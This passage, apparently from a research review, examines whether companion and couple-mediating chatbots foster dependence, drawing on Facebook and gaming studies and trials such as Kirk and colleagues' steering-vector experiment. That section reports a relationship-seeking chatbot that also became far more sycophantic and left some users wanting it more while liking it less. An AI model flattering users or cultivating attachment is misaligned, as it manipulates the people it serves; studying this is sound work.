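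Researchers have also begun to study whether chatbots displace contact with other people. In *Impact of media dependence*, Yuan, Cheng and Duan surveyed 428 Replika users and found that those who were more emotionally involved with the chatbot also interacted more with other people. But they recruited mainly from online groups for Replika users, which probably attract the more sociable ones.

### Facebook as a way of coping with disconnection

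In *A two-process view of Facebook use and relatedness need-satisfaction*, Sheldon, Abad and Hinsch (2011) set out to explain why people who used Facebook more felt both more connected to others and more disconnected.

They explained this with two processes. Feeling disconnected drives people to use Facebook to cope, and using it then gives them some connection. The connection doesn't remove the disconnection, because the two feelings are partly separate. Someone can enjoy an hour of messages from old friends and still feel left out at work. Chen, Li and Liu (2021) later surveyed 494 Chinese students in *The Relationships Among Relatedness Frustration, Affiliation Motivation, and WeChat Engagement* and found a correlation of only −.40 between the two feelings, when exact opposites would give −1.

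To test the explanation, Sheldon and colleagues had people give up Facebook for 48 hours. Their sense of connection fell, but on average they felt no more disconnected than before. They could then use Facebook freely for another 48 hours. Those who felt more disconnected after the break than before it used Facebook more, but how much connection people had lost didn't predict how much they used it. So people seem to have gone back because they felt disconnected, not because they missed feeling connected.

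In another of their studies, people set themselves a goal of using Facebook less. Those who felt more disconnected at the start did worse at it.

These findings fit the idea that Facebook eases people's sense of disconnection without resolving it, but the two-day test may have been too short for anyone's friendships to get better or worse. Sheldon and colleagues controlled whether people could use Facebook, but not how disconnected they felt, so the link between disconnection and later use is still a correlation.

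Later research is mixed. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* reports that a week of restriction didn't make people want to use social media more. It also describes an earlier study in which a week of abstinence did increase cravings, and about 60% of participants broke the abstinence at least once.

The Chinese survey fits the theory less well than its abstract suggests. Chen and colleagues expected students who felt cut off from others to want company more and therefore to use the messaging app WeChat more. Instead, these students wanted company slightly less (r = −.13) and used the app about as much as anyone else, but they blocked people and hid their own updates more (β = .26). Perhaps people reach out when they are briefly lonely but start to protect themselves after years of loneliness. A single survey can't show whether that is right.

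### How a couple could get stuck

Suppose Nadia and Tom, the imaginary couple from the previous section, talk well only when the chatbot is there. By Thursday they have discussed nothing but shopping and the car, and both feel distant. They open the chatbot, which asks a good question, and Tom says something that has been bothering him for weeks. Nadia is kind about it, and they go to bed feeling close. At breakfast they are as awkward as ever, because neither knows how to start a conversation like that and the chatbot had started it for them. By the following Thursday they feel distant again.

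This is the Facebook loop, with the important difference that Nadia and Tom get closeness with each other, as the chatbot's designers hope. They would report a success on a questionnaire after every session and truthfully say that the chatbot helps. But they would still open it because they feel distant from each other, and a month of good Thursdays would have done nothing to change that.

If the Facebook results carry over, couples who gave up the chatbot for a few days would feel somewhat less close, and those who came to feel most distant would use it most afterwards. Couples who felt distant to begin with would also find it hardest to cut down. This is a problem for fading, because the couples with the most to learn may be the least willing to give up the help.

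The loop needn't be harmful, since a couple who feel close once a week are better off than a couple who never do. It becomes harmful if the weekly relief is enough to stop them from ever fixing the problems they have during the rest of the week.

There is also good reason to think a mediating chatbot could break the loop, because it coaches partners in what to say and prompts one to support the other. Facebook let people reach their friends but didn't coach them, and neither the early internet nor the games that psychologists have studied prompted this kind of support. The chatbot could therefore address the lack itself. If Tom learns from it how to ask Nadia a real question, breakfast should get less awkward and they should have fewer bad Thursdays. We can't judge from research on older technologies how likely this is.

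### Wanting to play and having to play

The loop concerns what leads people to use a technology on a particular day. The Canadian psychologist Robert Vallerand studies how a favourite activity fits into the rest of a person's life. He defines a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that someone loves, finds important and spends a lot of time on. In his account, people can internalise such an activity, or make it part of who they are, in two ways.

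*Harmonious passion* comes from autonomous internalisation, meaning the person has taken up the activity freely and can put it down when something else matters more. In *obsessive passion*, which comes from controlled internalisation, the person feels they have to do the activity even though they love it, because their self-esteem or acceptance by others has become tied to it or because its excitement is hard to resist. Vallerand's questionnaire measures whether the activity is in harmony with the other things in the person's life and whether they feel emotionally dependent on it.

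Vallerand and colleagues surveyed keen cyclists in Quebec in the summer and contacted them again in February. Those still cycling outdoors in the Canadian winter had scored higher on obsessive passion. So knowing that a habit has lasted isn't enough, because people may keep up a habit that has stopped being good for them.

Przybylski, Weinstein and colleagues applied the distinction to video games in *Having to versus Wanting to Play* (2009), a survey of 1,324 players. People with more obsessive passion played longer, enjoyed it less and felt tenser afterwards, while those with more harmonious passion enjoyed playing more and felt energised by it. Long hours went with lower well-being only when obsessive passion was high. This is probably the best evidence that reasons for use matter more than the amount of use.

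The survey also found more obsessive passion among people whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were poorly met in life, much as disconnected people turned to Facebook. But like most research on games and social media, the survey is correlational. Feeling driven to play may make people unhappy, or unhappy people may feel driven to play because the game is the one thing that goes well for them. Obsessive players also played more, so long hours can be a warning sign even if the hours themselves do no damage.

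Limited evidence suggests the same pattern for social media. In a conference poster, *Effects of Facebook Use on Well-Being*, Manuoğlu (2017) reports that autonomous motivation for using Facebook predicted greater well-being, and that this was connected with how well Facebook met people's needs that day.

For couples, this adds a source of pressure. The pressure on Tom to join the Sunday chat came from Nadia, but she may be under pressure too, even though nobody is making her take part. Her passion for the chat is harmonious if she cancels it without worry when friends visit, and closer to obsessive if missing a Sunday makes her feel that the relationship is getting worse. She would probably say she values the chats in either case, so a questionnaire would need a question about what happens when she misses one.

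### In the app, in the conversation and in life

A chatbot can meet someone's needs while they are using it and frustrate those needs for the rest of the week. The METUX model (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), which Peters, Calvo and Ryan published in 2018, accounts for this by assessing SDT's three needs at several levels. A running app, for instance, may be pleasant to use without making anyone feel more capable when they run, and someone who loves running may still neglect their family for it. Three of the model's levels matter most for a couple.

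| Level | Question for Nadia and Tom |
| --- | --- |
| Inside the app | Do they feel free, capable and cared for while the chatbot is running? |
| The behaviour it supports | Do they feel this way when they talk to each other, including when it is off? |
| Life as a whole | Are they better off overall, or has the chatbot crowded out friends, sleep or time together? |

In the Echo experiment, the warmer versions scored much better on measures of app use, but people's ratings of their relationship barely changed. A loop like Nadia and Tom's would show a similar pattern, with excellent scores in the top rows of the table and no improvement in the middle rows.

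Much of what users say about chatbots and needs also concerns the app. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, an analysis of Reddit discussions, connects relatedness with companionship and intimacy, competence with advice on coping, and autonomy with reflection on moral, existential and spiritual questions. The last link stretches the theory, because someone could discuss the meaning of life with a chatbot every night while feeling unable to stop, and that wouldn't be autonomy in SDT's sense.

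In *Conceptualising Reflective Use*, Schulz and Speck (2026) draw on research on AI at work to explain that the same tool can strengthen people's sense of competence if they experience it as extending their abilities, or weaken it if they experience it as replacing those abilities. Tom could feel either way about a chatbot that gives him an opening line.

### When young adults say they depend on AI

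In the 2026 study *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week described what dependence on AI meant to them. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent. They typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the other participants. Session length did not differ significantly between the two groups.

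Laws in some US states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours. One participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Someone like that might never see the warning, because they might never use the chatbot for more than five minutes at a time.

The result seems to favour amount of use over motives as an explanation for dependence, at least if amount means how often people turn to the chatbot. But people probably judge their own dependence partly by how often they notice themselves opening the app, so some link between frequency and dependence was almost certain to appear.

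The findings on motives fit SDT less well. People who felt dependent agreed more strongly that they used AI to improve their abilities, which seems like a good, autonomous reason. They may sincerely want to improve but still let the AI do the work that would give them practice. Several said they had done this with schoolwork, and one programmer noticed their coding skills fading as they spent more time reviewing the AI's code. Of the 15 chatbot design features the researchers asked about, only validation of users' thoughts and feelings clearly separated people who felt dependent from those who didn't. People who felt dependent said this validation had somewhat increased their use.

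Existing questionnaires about AI dependence largely failed to identify these people. On average, even those who called themselves dependent disagreed with the items. Both they and the other respondents typically gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether they would be unable to bear losing access to chatbots. Perhaps the questionnaires, many of which borrow from research on addiction, cover the wrong signs. Or perhaps young adults use the word "dependent" for something milder. They described turning to AI first for almost everything, using it to save effort, and letting it do their learning, deciding and emotional work.

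Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship, but some of the answers concerned relationships. One person used AI to help console friends and family. Another had watched someone become unable to communicate with people without first asking a chatbot what to say. This is an onlooker's impression, and the researchers didn't test anyone's skills, but it suggests what dependence might look like in a couple. When Nadia asks Tom what's wrong, for example, he might consult a chatbot before answering. If he isn't distressed and doesn't crave anything, a questionnaire modelled on addiction probably wouldn't detect a problem.

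## What month-long trials show about wanting a chatbot

Only some of the people who rely on a chatbot come to miss it, and researchers can find out why by randomly assigning people different versions for several weeks. Most research on Facebook and games lacked this random assignment. In the chatbot trials so far, each person talked to the chatbot without a partner present.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a particularly large trial in which UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an activity, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other, as when a gambler feels driven to keep playing a game that has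 stopped being fun. Someone who wants a chatbot more and more while enjoying it less may be becoming dependent on it.

### Adjusting how much the chatbot sought a relationship

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many steps, called layers, before producing each word. The researchers trained an extra list of numbers, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply was relationship-seeking, for instance joking, claiming to have feelings or showing an interest in getting closer to the user, and the other was formal and distant. Adding the vector to the model's numbers at one layer made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made formal, distant replies more likely.

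They could also set the strength by multiplying the vector by a fraction before adding it. The trial used five settings from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Instructing a model to be friendly is less reliable, because a user can ask it to stop. In simulated conversations, such requests shifted instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale and barely moved the steered one.

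The vector also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, settings slightly beyond those used in the trial. People who got a relationship-seeking chatbot therefore probably also got a more flattering one, and we can't tell which quality they responded to.

Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of the five settings and to a type of topic. Half talked about personal matters such as health, work and relationships, while the other half debated UK policy. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers didn't randomly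 assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence than comparisons within each one.

### Enjoyment faded and sadness grew

People rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after every conversation. At first, they found the relationship-seeking versions (settings above 0) 11 points more engaging than the distant ones (settings below 0). By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest came from people finding the distant ones more engaging over time.

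Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people each Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster the more the chatbot sought a relationship (p = .045).

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. They were also about to lose a paid daily routine, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. That could explain why sadness rose with every version of the chatbot, but not why it rose faster with the warmer versions.

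Ratings like these are easy to give, so the researchers also tested whether people would spend extra time on the chatbot. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye, for the same pay. 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as in the single-session study. But people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to distant ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the most distant version. Of those who said goodbye to the most distant version, 15.8% came away feeling more negative about it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

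The table shows the average effects of the chatbot's style and of the topics over the whole trial, in points on the 0–100 scales.

| What people rated | Relationship-seeking rather than distant | Emotional topics rather than policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging it was | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
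| Reliance on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Emotional topics had the largest effect on reliance, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, even though people found these conversations less helpful than the debates. Some of that gap comes from the measure of reliance, which combined how much people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice that week. A talk about a difficult boss produces advice that someone can use that week, which a debate about government policy rarely does. So the 8.6-point gap shows that people found more use for the chatbot in their own lives, but not necessarily that they would struggle without it.

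Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth setting of +0.5. At +1, the chatbot's displays of emotion and stories about its supposed life seem to have put some people off.

### One person in 23, and what that means

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Liked the chatbot more | Liked the chatbot less |
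| --- | --- | --- |
| **Became sadder at parting** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Became less sad at parting** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23.0% of participants in the top-right cell, who became sadder at parting but came to like the chatbot less, as showing signs that dependence was forming. Much of that share could arise without any special process. About 68% of all participants became sadder at parting and about 41% came to like the chatbot less. If these changes had been unrelated, about 28% would have shown both, which is more than the share who did, so liking and wanting still tended to move together. The table also records only the direction of each change, so someone whose ratings barely moved falls in the same cell as someone who became miserable.

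The random assignments are more informative, because they show whether the chatbot's style changed how many people ended up in that cell. Kirk and colleagues express this effect as a *number needed to harm*, which doctors use for the side effects of drugs. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to have the bad outcome. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the two groups.

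For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a distant one, there was about one extra case of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking chatbot and 21% with a distant one. So among 23 people who use the relationship-seeking kind, about six will show the pattern, but about five of them would have done so with the distant kind anyway. One in 23 is therefore the added risk from the relationship-seeking kind, not the share of its users who are affected.

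A lower number means a larger effect. Emotional topics alone also gave 23. The number was 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot to people who debated policy with a distant one. This comparison is the most relevant to companionship and has the strongest statistical support (p = .002). The result for relationship-seeking alone is borderline, because its p-value of .025 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect an effect in only one direction.

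"Harm" is also a strong word for a combination of ratings. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had made unusually distant, so we can't tell from the trial how much more common the pattern is than it would be with an ordinary chatbot, let alone with no chatbot.

### Is it bad to be sad at parting?

People also feel sad when they say goodbye to friends. A Harvard article on AI companions lists four signs of attachment: distress at separation, wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world independently. A happily married person might well show all four. One could therefore object that Kirk and colleagues may have observed ordinary bonds forming and called them dependence. The decline in enjoyment doesn't settle the question, since excitement also fades in good marriages.

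They reply that in a healthy relationship, attachment deepens as the relationship matures and brings benefits. In the trial, people grew sadder about losing the chatbot even as their sense of connection with it and of being understood by it fell by an average of 1.7 points a week. The fall was faster with relationship-seeking versions.

This is a good reply, though the changes are small. A fall of 1.7 points a week adds up to about 5 points between the first rating and the last. People still felt considerably better understood by the relationship-seeking versions, whose average lead of 10 points probably shrank by only two or three. The ratings don't look like those of a deepening friendship, or much like those of an addiction.

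The fourth sign of attachment would be a better test. In Feeney's research on couples, people with a dependable partner coped better alone. If a chatbot worked the same way, someone attached to it should become braver with other people. Kirk and colleagues' questions about attachment didn't cover this.

### Little change in people's social lives

A month of relationship-seeking AI didn't leave users lonelier or less connected to friends and family, as it should have if chatbots quickly replace people. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on loneliness and social connectedness into a score for social health. The relationship-seeking versions changed that score by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), which leaves little room for harm on average. Emotional health didn't differ between the versions either, although people felt slightly better right after talking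 to a relationship-seeking one.

People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.06 standard deviations). But they did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity more than direct harm. Their explanation is plausible, but it depends on comparing the two separate studies, and it isn't obvious why arguing about policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

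The trial may also have involved too little chatbot use to displace anything. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to at most three hours and twenty minutes in a month. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a night could have a very different experience.

Another randomised trial had similar results. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater influence on their relationships with family and friends. But the researchers didn't assign people to see it that way, so the perception may not have caused the difference.

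### People who chose to talk more

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, but let them decide how much to talk. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

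The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more consistently did worse, whichever version they got.

The trial can't establish whether heavy use harmed them, because it randomised the voice and the type of conversation, not the hours. As with the early internet users, a setback such as a break-up could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk. Asking about loneliness at the start wouldn't rule this out, because the break-up might come later. OpenAI also describes the link between extended daily use and worse outcomes as a correlation that doesn't establish a cause.

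When Fang and colleagues released the first version of the paper in March 2025, OpenAI's summary said that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. If anything, that conflicts with Kirk and colleagues' finding that emotional topics increase reliance. The effect is gone in the latest version, so readers can disregard the earlier claim. Claims about heavy users in a particular condition are fragile anyway, because the condition can influence who becomes a heavy user, and then the researchers are no longer comparing similar people.

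Voice and topic may still matter, even though their effects weren't significant. Fang and colleagues had about 330 people for each type of conversation, while Kirk and colleagues had about 1,000 for each of theirs, so the smaller trial could more easily have missed a modest effect. Neither trial found that the version people got made a measurable difference to their social lives within a month.

### Confiding in Character.AI

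People who take up companion chatbots on their own may be more vulnerable than volunteers in a trial. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

Only 11.8% of the users gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words. People sought emotional or social support in about 80% of the donated sessions. This suggests that people's stated reasons for opening a chatbot poorly predict how they end up using it. Couples who say they use a mediator "just for the questions" could be using it for more than that.

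Users who sought companionship had lower well-being than the others, whether the researchers identified them from their stated reasons (β = −0.48), their descriptions (β = −0.32) or their chats (β = −0.27). Among those who gave companionship as their main reason, the link was stronger if they used the chatbots intensively or disclosed more to them. Only about 130 people gave that reason, though, and neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions. Disclosure between people usually goes with closeness and well-being, so the disclosure result, if it holds up, may be a warning about confiding in a machine.

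Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappiness may lead people to seek companionship and to disclose more, rather than the other way round. The chats also suggest this, because where people disclosed most, they often wrote about emotional distress and sometimes about suicidal thoughts, and someone in that state already has low well-being before the chat begins.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, but there was no sign that this made up for the missing human support. Zhang and colleagues also found that the link between a large network and well-being was weaker among intensive users (β = −0.11). They suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human relationships. The same result can also be read as showing that intensive use went with higher well-being in general, and more so among people with few others to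 turn to. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) says that intense use went with poor well-being in people with small networks. Zhang and colleagues' figures show the opposite for use in general, but their results for companionship use are worrying.

Single users were slightly less likely than others to give companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots (β = −0.05), and they used them less intensively. Having a partner therefore doesn't seem to stop people from looking for company in a chatbot. Some may do so because their relationship is going badly, but we can't tell from the survey.

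### What might carry over to a couple

A couple who used a mediating chatbot every week would get three of the things that Kirk and colleagues studied: warmth, emotional topics and repeated use. Echo was instructed to act much like a best friend, and its questions were deliberately personal.

A chatbot may have some of the warmth even if its designers didn't ask for it. Kirk and colleagues studied the replies of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model scored about +0.3 on their steering scale, not far below the +0.5 at which attachment peaked. Another AI model scored the replies, and the study doesn't cover models released in 2026. Still, anyone who builds a mediator on a general model should check how relationship-seeking it already is before adding more warmth.

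No human answered the people in these trials, so any feeling of being understood had to come from the software, and that feeling faded. In a couple, the partner can answer. When Nadia tells the group chat that she is frightened about money, Tom can reply that he is too, and he can remember on Saturday that she said it. If his replies are what she enjoys, the evenings might keep their appeal long after the chatbot has become predictable.

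A partner's involvement also makes it harder to interpret a user's wanting the chatbot. Suppose the couple's subscription lapses and Nadia agrees that she feels sad about the end of the conversations with the chatbot. She may miss the chatbot, or she may miss an hour of Tom's full attention. Her score on Kirk and colleagues' question would be the same in both cases, although missing the chatbot would be a sign of dependence on it and missing Tom's attention would be a sign of reliance on him.

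Reliance increased after emotional conversations, in the sense that people more often wished they could take their problems to the chatbot between sessions. The trials also can't show whether someone with a partner in the next room would wish for the same thing or take the problem to the partner.

The trials are more useful for deciding how a mediator should behave. People found the distant versions just as helpful as the relationship-seeking ones and came to enjoy them more over time. SpeakSoftly's matter-of-fact guide also did about as well as its empathetic one. So a fairly plain mediator might be nearly as useful and give people less to miss. I wouldn't make it as cold as Kirk and colleagues' most distant version, which left some people with bad feelings at the end. Shy couples may also need some encouragement before they open up.

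First impressions are a poor guide to how relationship-seeking a chatbot should be. The relationship-seeking versions had their biggest advantage on the first day, and every rating of Echo comes from a first meeting. In Kirk and colleagues' single-session study, one conversation with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. An evening with Echo probably didn't leave anyone longing for it, but that is little evidence of what would happen to a couple who talked to it every week.

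## Whether partners keep the skill when the chatbot is gone

A couple may need a chatbot even if they wouldn't miss it. Nadia might feel nothing when the subscription lapses, then find that neither she nor Tom knows how to start a conversation the next time he comes home upset. If partners outgrow a mediating chatbot, as Echo's designers hope, they should talk roughly as well without it as they did with it. Their conversations should get worse if they were still relying on it for part of the work.

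### Why teachers withdraw their help

The idea of scaffolding comes from research on small children. In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor left as much as possible to the child and stepped in when the child got stuck. The tutor handled the parts that were too hard so that the child could concentrate on the parts within reach. Wood and colleagues noted the risk that a child might come to depend too much on the tutor.

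Later researchers made fading, the gradual withdrawal of help, part of the idea of scaffolding. A child who places the last block while an adult holds the others steady hasn't yet learned to build a pyramid. Each time the tutor steps back, the child has to do something the tutor was doing, and the tutor finds out whether the child can.

Because Echo picks the question and reminds each partner to respond, a couple may get very good at supportive replies without practising how to notice that the other is upset or how to raise a difficult subject. Fading would hand these tasks to the couple one at a time. Couple therapists already do something similar in exercises called enactments. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the therapist coaches partners while they speak directly to each other, so that they come to manage more by themselves.

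Warm replies that Echo has prompted are therefore weak evidence of learning. Low scores can also mislead, because a couple whose chatbot gives them less help may struggle more on a Sunday evening but learn more from it.

### A warning from maths lessons

An experiment in a Turkish high school shows how much performance can differ with and without help. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand students maths problems to practise. Some could use an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some used a version that gave teacher-prepared hints and was told not to reveal the answers, and the rest had no AI. In practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those with no AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher.

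Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, apparently because many had just asked it for answers. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI.

An assistant that writes Tom's apology for him resembles the ordinary version. Echo and SpeakSoftly are closer to the tutor, since they leave the wording to the partners. But the tutor only avoided the harm, since students who had used it did far better in practice and no better in the exam. A mediator with the same effect would improve a couple's conversations while they used it but leave them no better at talking on their own.

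The analogy is loose, though. A student can copy an answer and skip the thinking, but there is no answer to copy when Nadia is worried about her mother, and a kind reply from Tom may comfort her even if he learns nothing from writing it. The students without AI were still practising maths, whereas many couples without a chatbot wouldn't have had the conversation at all, so the chatbot may displace less practice. A school also takes the AI away on exam day, but a couple can keep theirs, so they would mainly notice what they hadn't learned when trouble starts in the car, or in the middle of an argument when nobody wants to open an app.

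### Practising with a program, then talking to a person

Results are more encouraging for people who practised with a language model and then talked to a human without it. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested a program, Noora, on 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 who wanted to get better at social conversation. Noora presents a remark such as "My current job is too stressful", asks for a reply, then grades the reply and explains the grade. If someone answers "Well mine isn't", it suggests a more sympathetic response.

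Half of the participants were assigned to practise ten remarks a day with Noora, five days a week, for about four weeks, while the other half waited. Before and after this period, each participant had a video conversation of about 20 minutes with an autism specialist, who included at least five openings for empathy, such as mentioning a bad headache or a great weekend at the beach. The share of openings that got an empathetic reply rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and from 29% to 31% in the waiting group.

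This is a proper test of unaided skill, since participants talked with a person and used no software, and the difference is large. In all but two of the final conversations, the specialist didn't know which group the participant was in. But the randomisation is weaker than it looks, because a malfunction spoiled the training of the first ten people assigned to Noora. Koegel and colleagues replaced them with ten newcomers, who seem to have been put in the group directly rather than at random. The Noora group also started lower, so it had more room to improve, and some of its gain may be a return to its usual level.

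Scores inside the program reflected little of this progress. Ten of the 14 people with enough data got more replies right at the end of the month than at the start, but only by about 13 percentage points on average. Practice scores were again a poor guide to what people could do alone, although this time they understated it.

A second study tested Noora with three autistic interns at a hospital. Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, reports that job coaches started short conversations with the interns without warning, for instance by mentioning a mistake at work. The interns began training at different times, and each one's replies improved after they started. The first intern's share of empathetic replies rose from about 50% to between 75% and 100%. The study shows that the skill carried over from the program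 to the workplace, but the interns were still practising three days a week during these tests, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasts once practice stops.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tried much shorter training with 968 American adults. Each person had three text chats of about four minutes with a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a worker who had just lost a job. Some people got written feedback from an AI coach after each of the first two chats. Others watched two videos, each under a minute long, got both the feedback and the videos, or got neither. The coach gave no help during the chats, so people had to apply its advice on their own.

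Another model scored the chats. People gained points for asking the other to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding, and lost points for unsolicited advice, dismissiveness and talking about themselves.

| Training between chats | Average gain in overall score | People who reliably improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 standard deviations | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 standard deviations | 21.6% |
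| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 standard deviations | 26.3% |

Practice without feedback led to almost no improvement. That matters for Echo, which asks people to be supportive but doesn't tell them when a reply misses the point. SpeakSoftly's comments on particular messages are closer to the coach's feedback. Even with the coach, more than three quarters of people didn't improve by more than the noise in the scores.

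The scores probably overstate how much the training helped. The same model, GPT-4o, played the troubled person, coached the participants and graded them on exactly what it had taught. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues showed pairs of chats to 150 people and asked which would make someone feel more heard. When two chats had very different scores, people usually preferred the higher-scoring one. From this, Kumar and colleagues conclude that an observer would prefer a coached person's later chat about two thirds of the time. But the statistical model fitted to those choices implies only about 58% for a gain of that size, so a listener might often not notice the improvement.

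People were very bad at judging their own performance, which is a more useful finding for research on couples. After their chats, 87% said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood the other person, and the grader agreed in only 9% of cases. The grader may have been too strict, but strictness alone can't explain why people's ratings of themselves were almost unrelated to their scores. This is another reason to give little weight to the SpeakSoftly users who said they now communicate more carefully in daily life.

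Neither Noora's users nor the people in Kumar and colleagues' experiment practised for conversations with a romantic partner. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left out close relationships, though they expect the underlying skill to be the same. Perhaps it is, but Nadia knows how Tom normally talks, and if he tells her that it sounds like she is feeling undervalued, she may wonder whether the words are his. The listener in these tests was also never to blame for the trouble, and it's much easier to be kind to someone who has lost a job than to someone who is angry because you forgot their birthday.

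### One conversation with Amanda

*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that recruited 258 people with a specific problem in their relationship and followed them for two weeks. Most lived in the UK, and on average they had been with their partner for over ten years. The researchers randomly assigned 130 of them to a single session with Amanda, which had instructions to act as a relationship therapist and to give no advice for at least the first ten exchanges.

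The other 128 spent about as long on a writing task that earlier research had found helped preserve marriage quality. They summarised a recent disagreement and then described how a neutral outsider who wanted the best for everyone would see it. They also wrote about what stops them from taking this view during an argument, and how they could do so over the next two weeks. Partners didn't take part in either session.

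Across the two groups, 13 of 14 measures improved over time. The exception was confidence in the relationship's future, which was already high. The table shows average scores before the session, just after it and two weeks later, when 240 people answered again.

| Measure | Amanda | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communication about the problem (seven-point scale) | 4.63 → 5.09 → 5.30 | 4.62 → 5.09 → 5.33 |
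| Distress about the problem (seven-point scale) | 3.92 → 3.57 → 3.20 | 3.50 → 3.37 → 2.82 |
| Partner demands, I withdraw (1–9) | 3.11 → 2.80 → 2.75 | 3.16 → 3.24 → 3.05 |
| Relationship satisfaction (total of four questions) | 15.89 → 16.30 → 16.46 | 16.58 → 16.75 → 16.95 |

The groups differed on only two measures. The writers were less distressed overall, but they already were before they wrote anything. Just after the session, people who had used Amanda reported less of the pattern in which their partner pushes for a discussion and they avoid it. This difference was no longer significant two weeks later, and with 14 outcomes, one such result could easily be due to chance.

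The trial can't show that either session caused the improvements, because everyone did one or the other. Relationship problems often ease over two weeks, and people who join a study because of a current problem may be at a low point. About two thirds of the rise in communication ratings came between the questionnaires just before and just after the session, before most people could have talked to their partner. That part of the rise can only show that people felt better about how they communicate. Vowels and colleagues asked at follow-up whether people had applied what they had learned with their partner, but the article doesn't report the answers.

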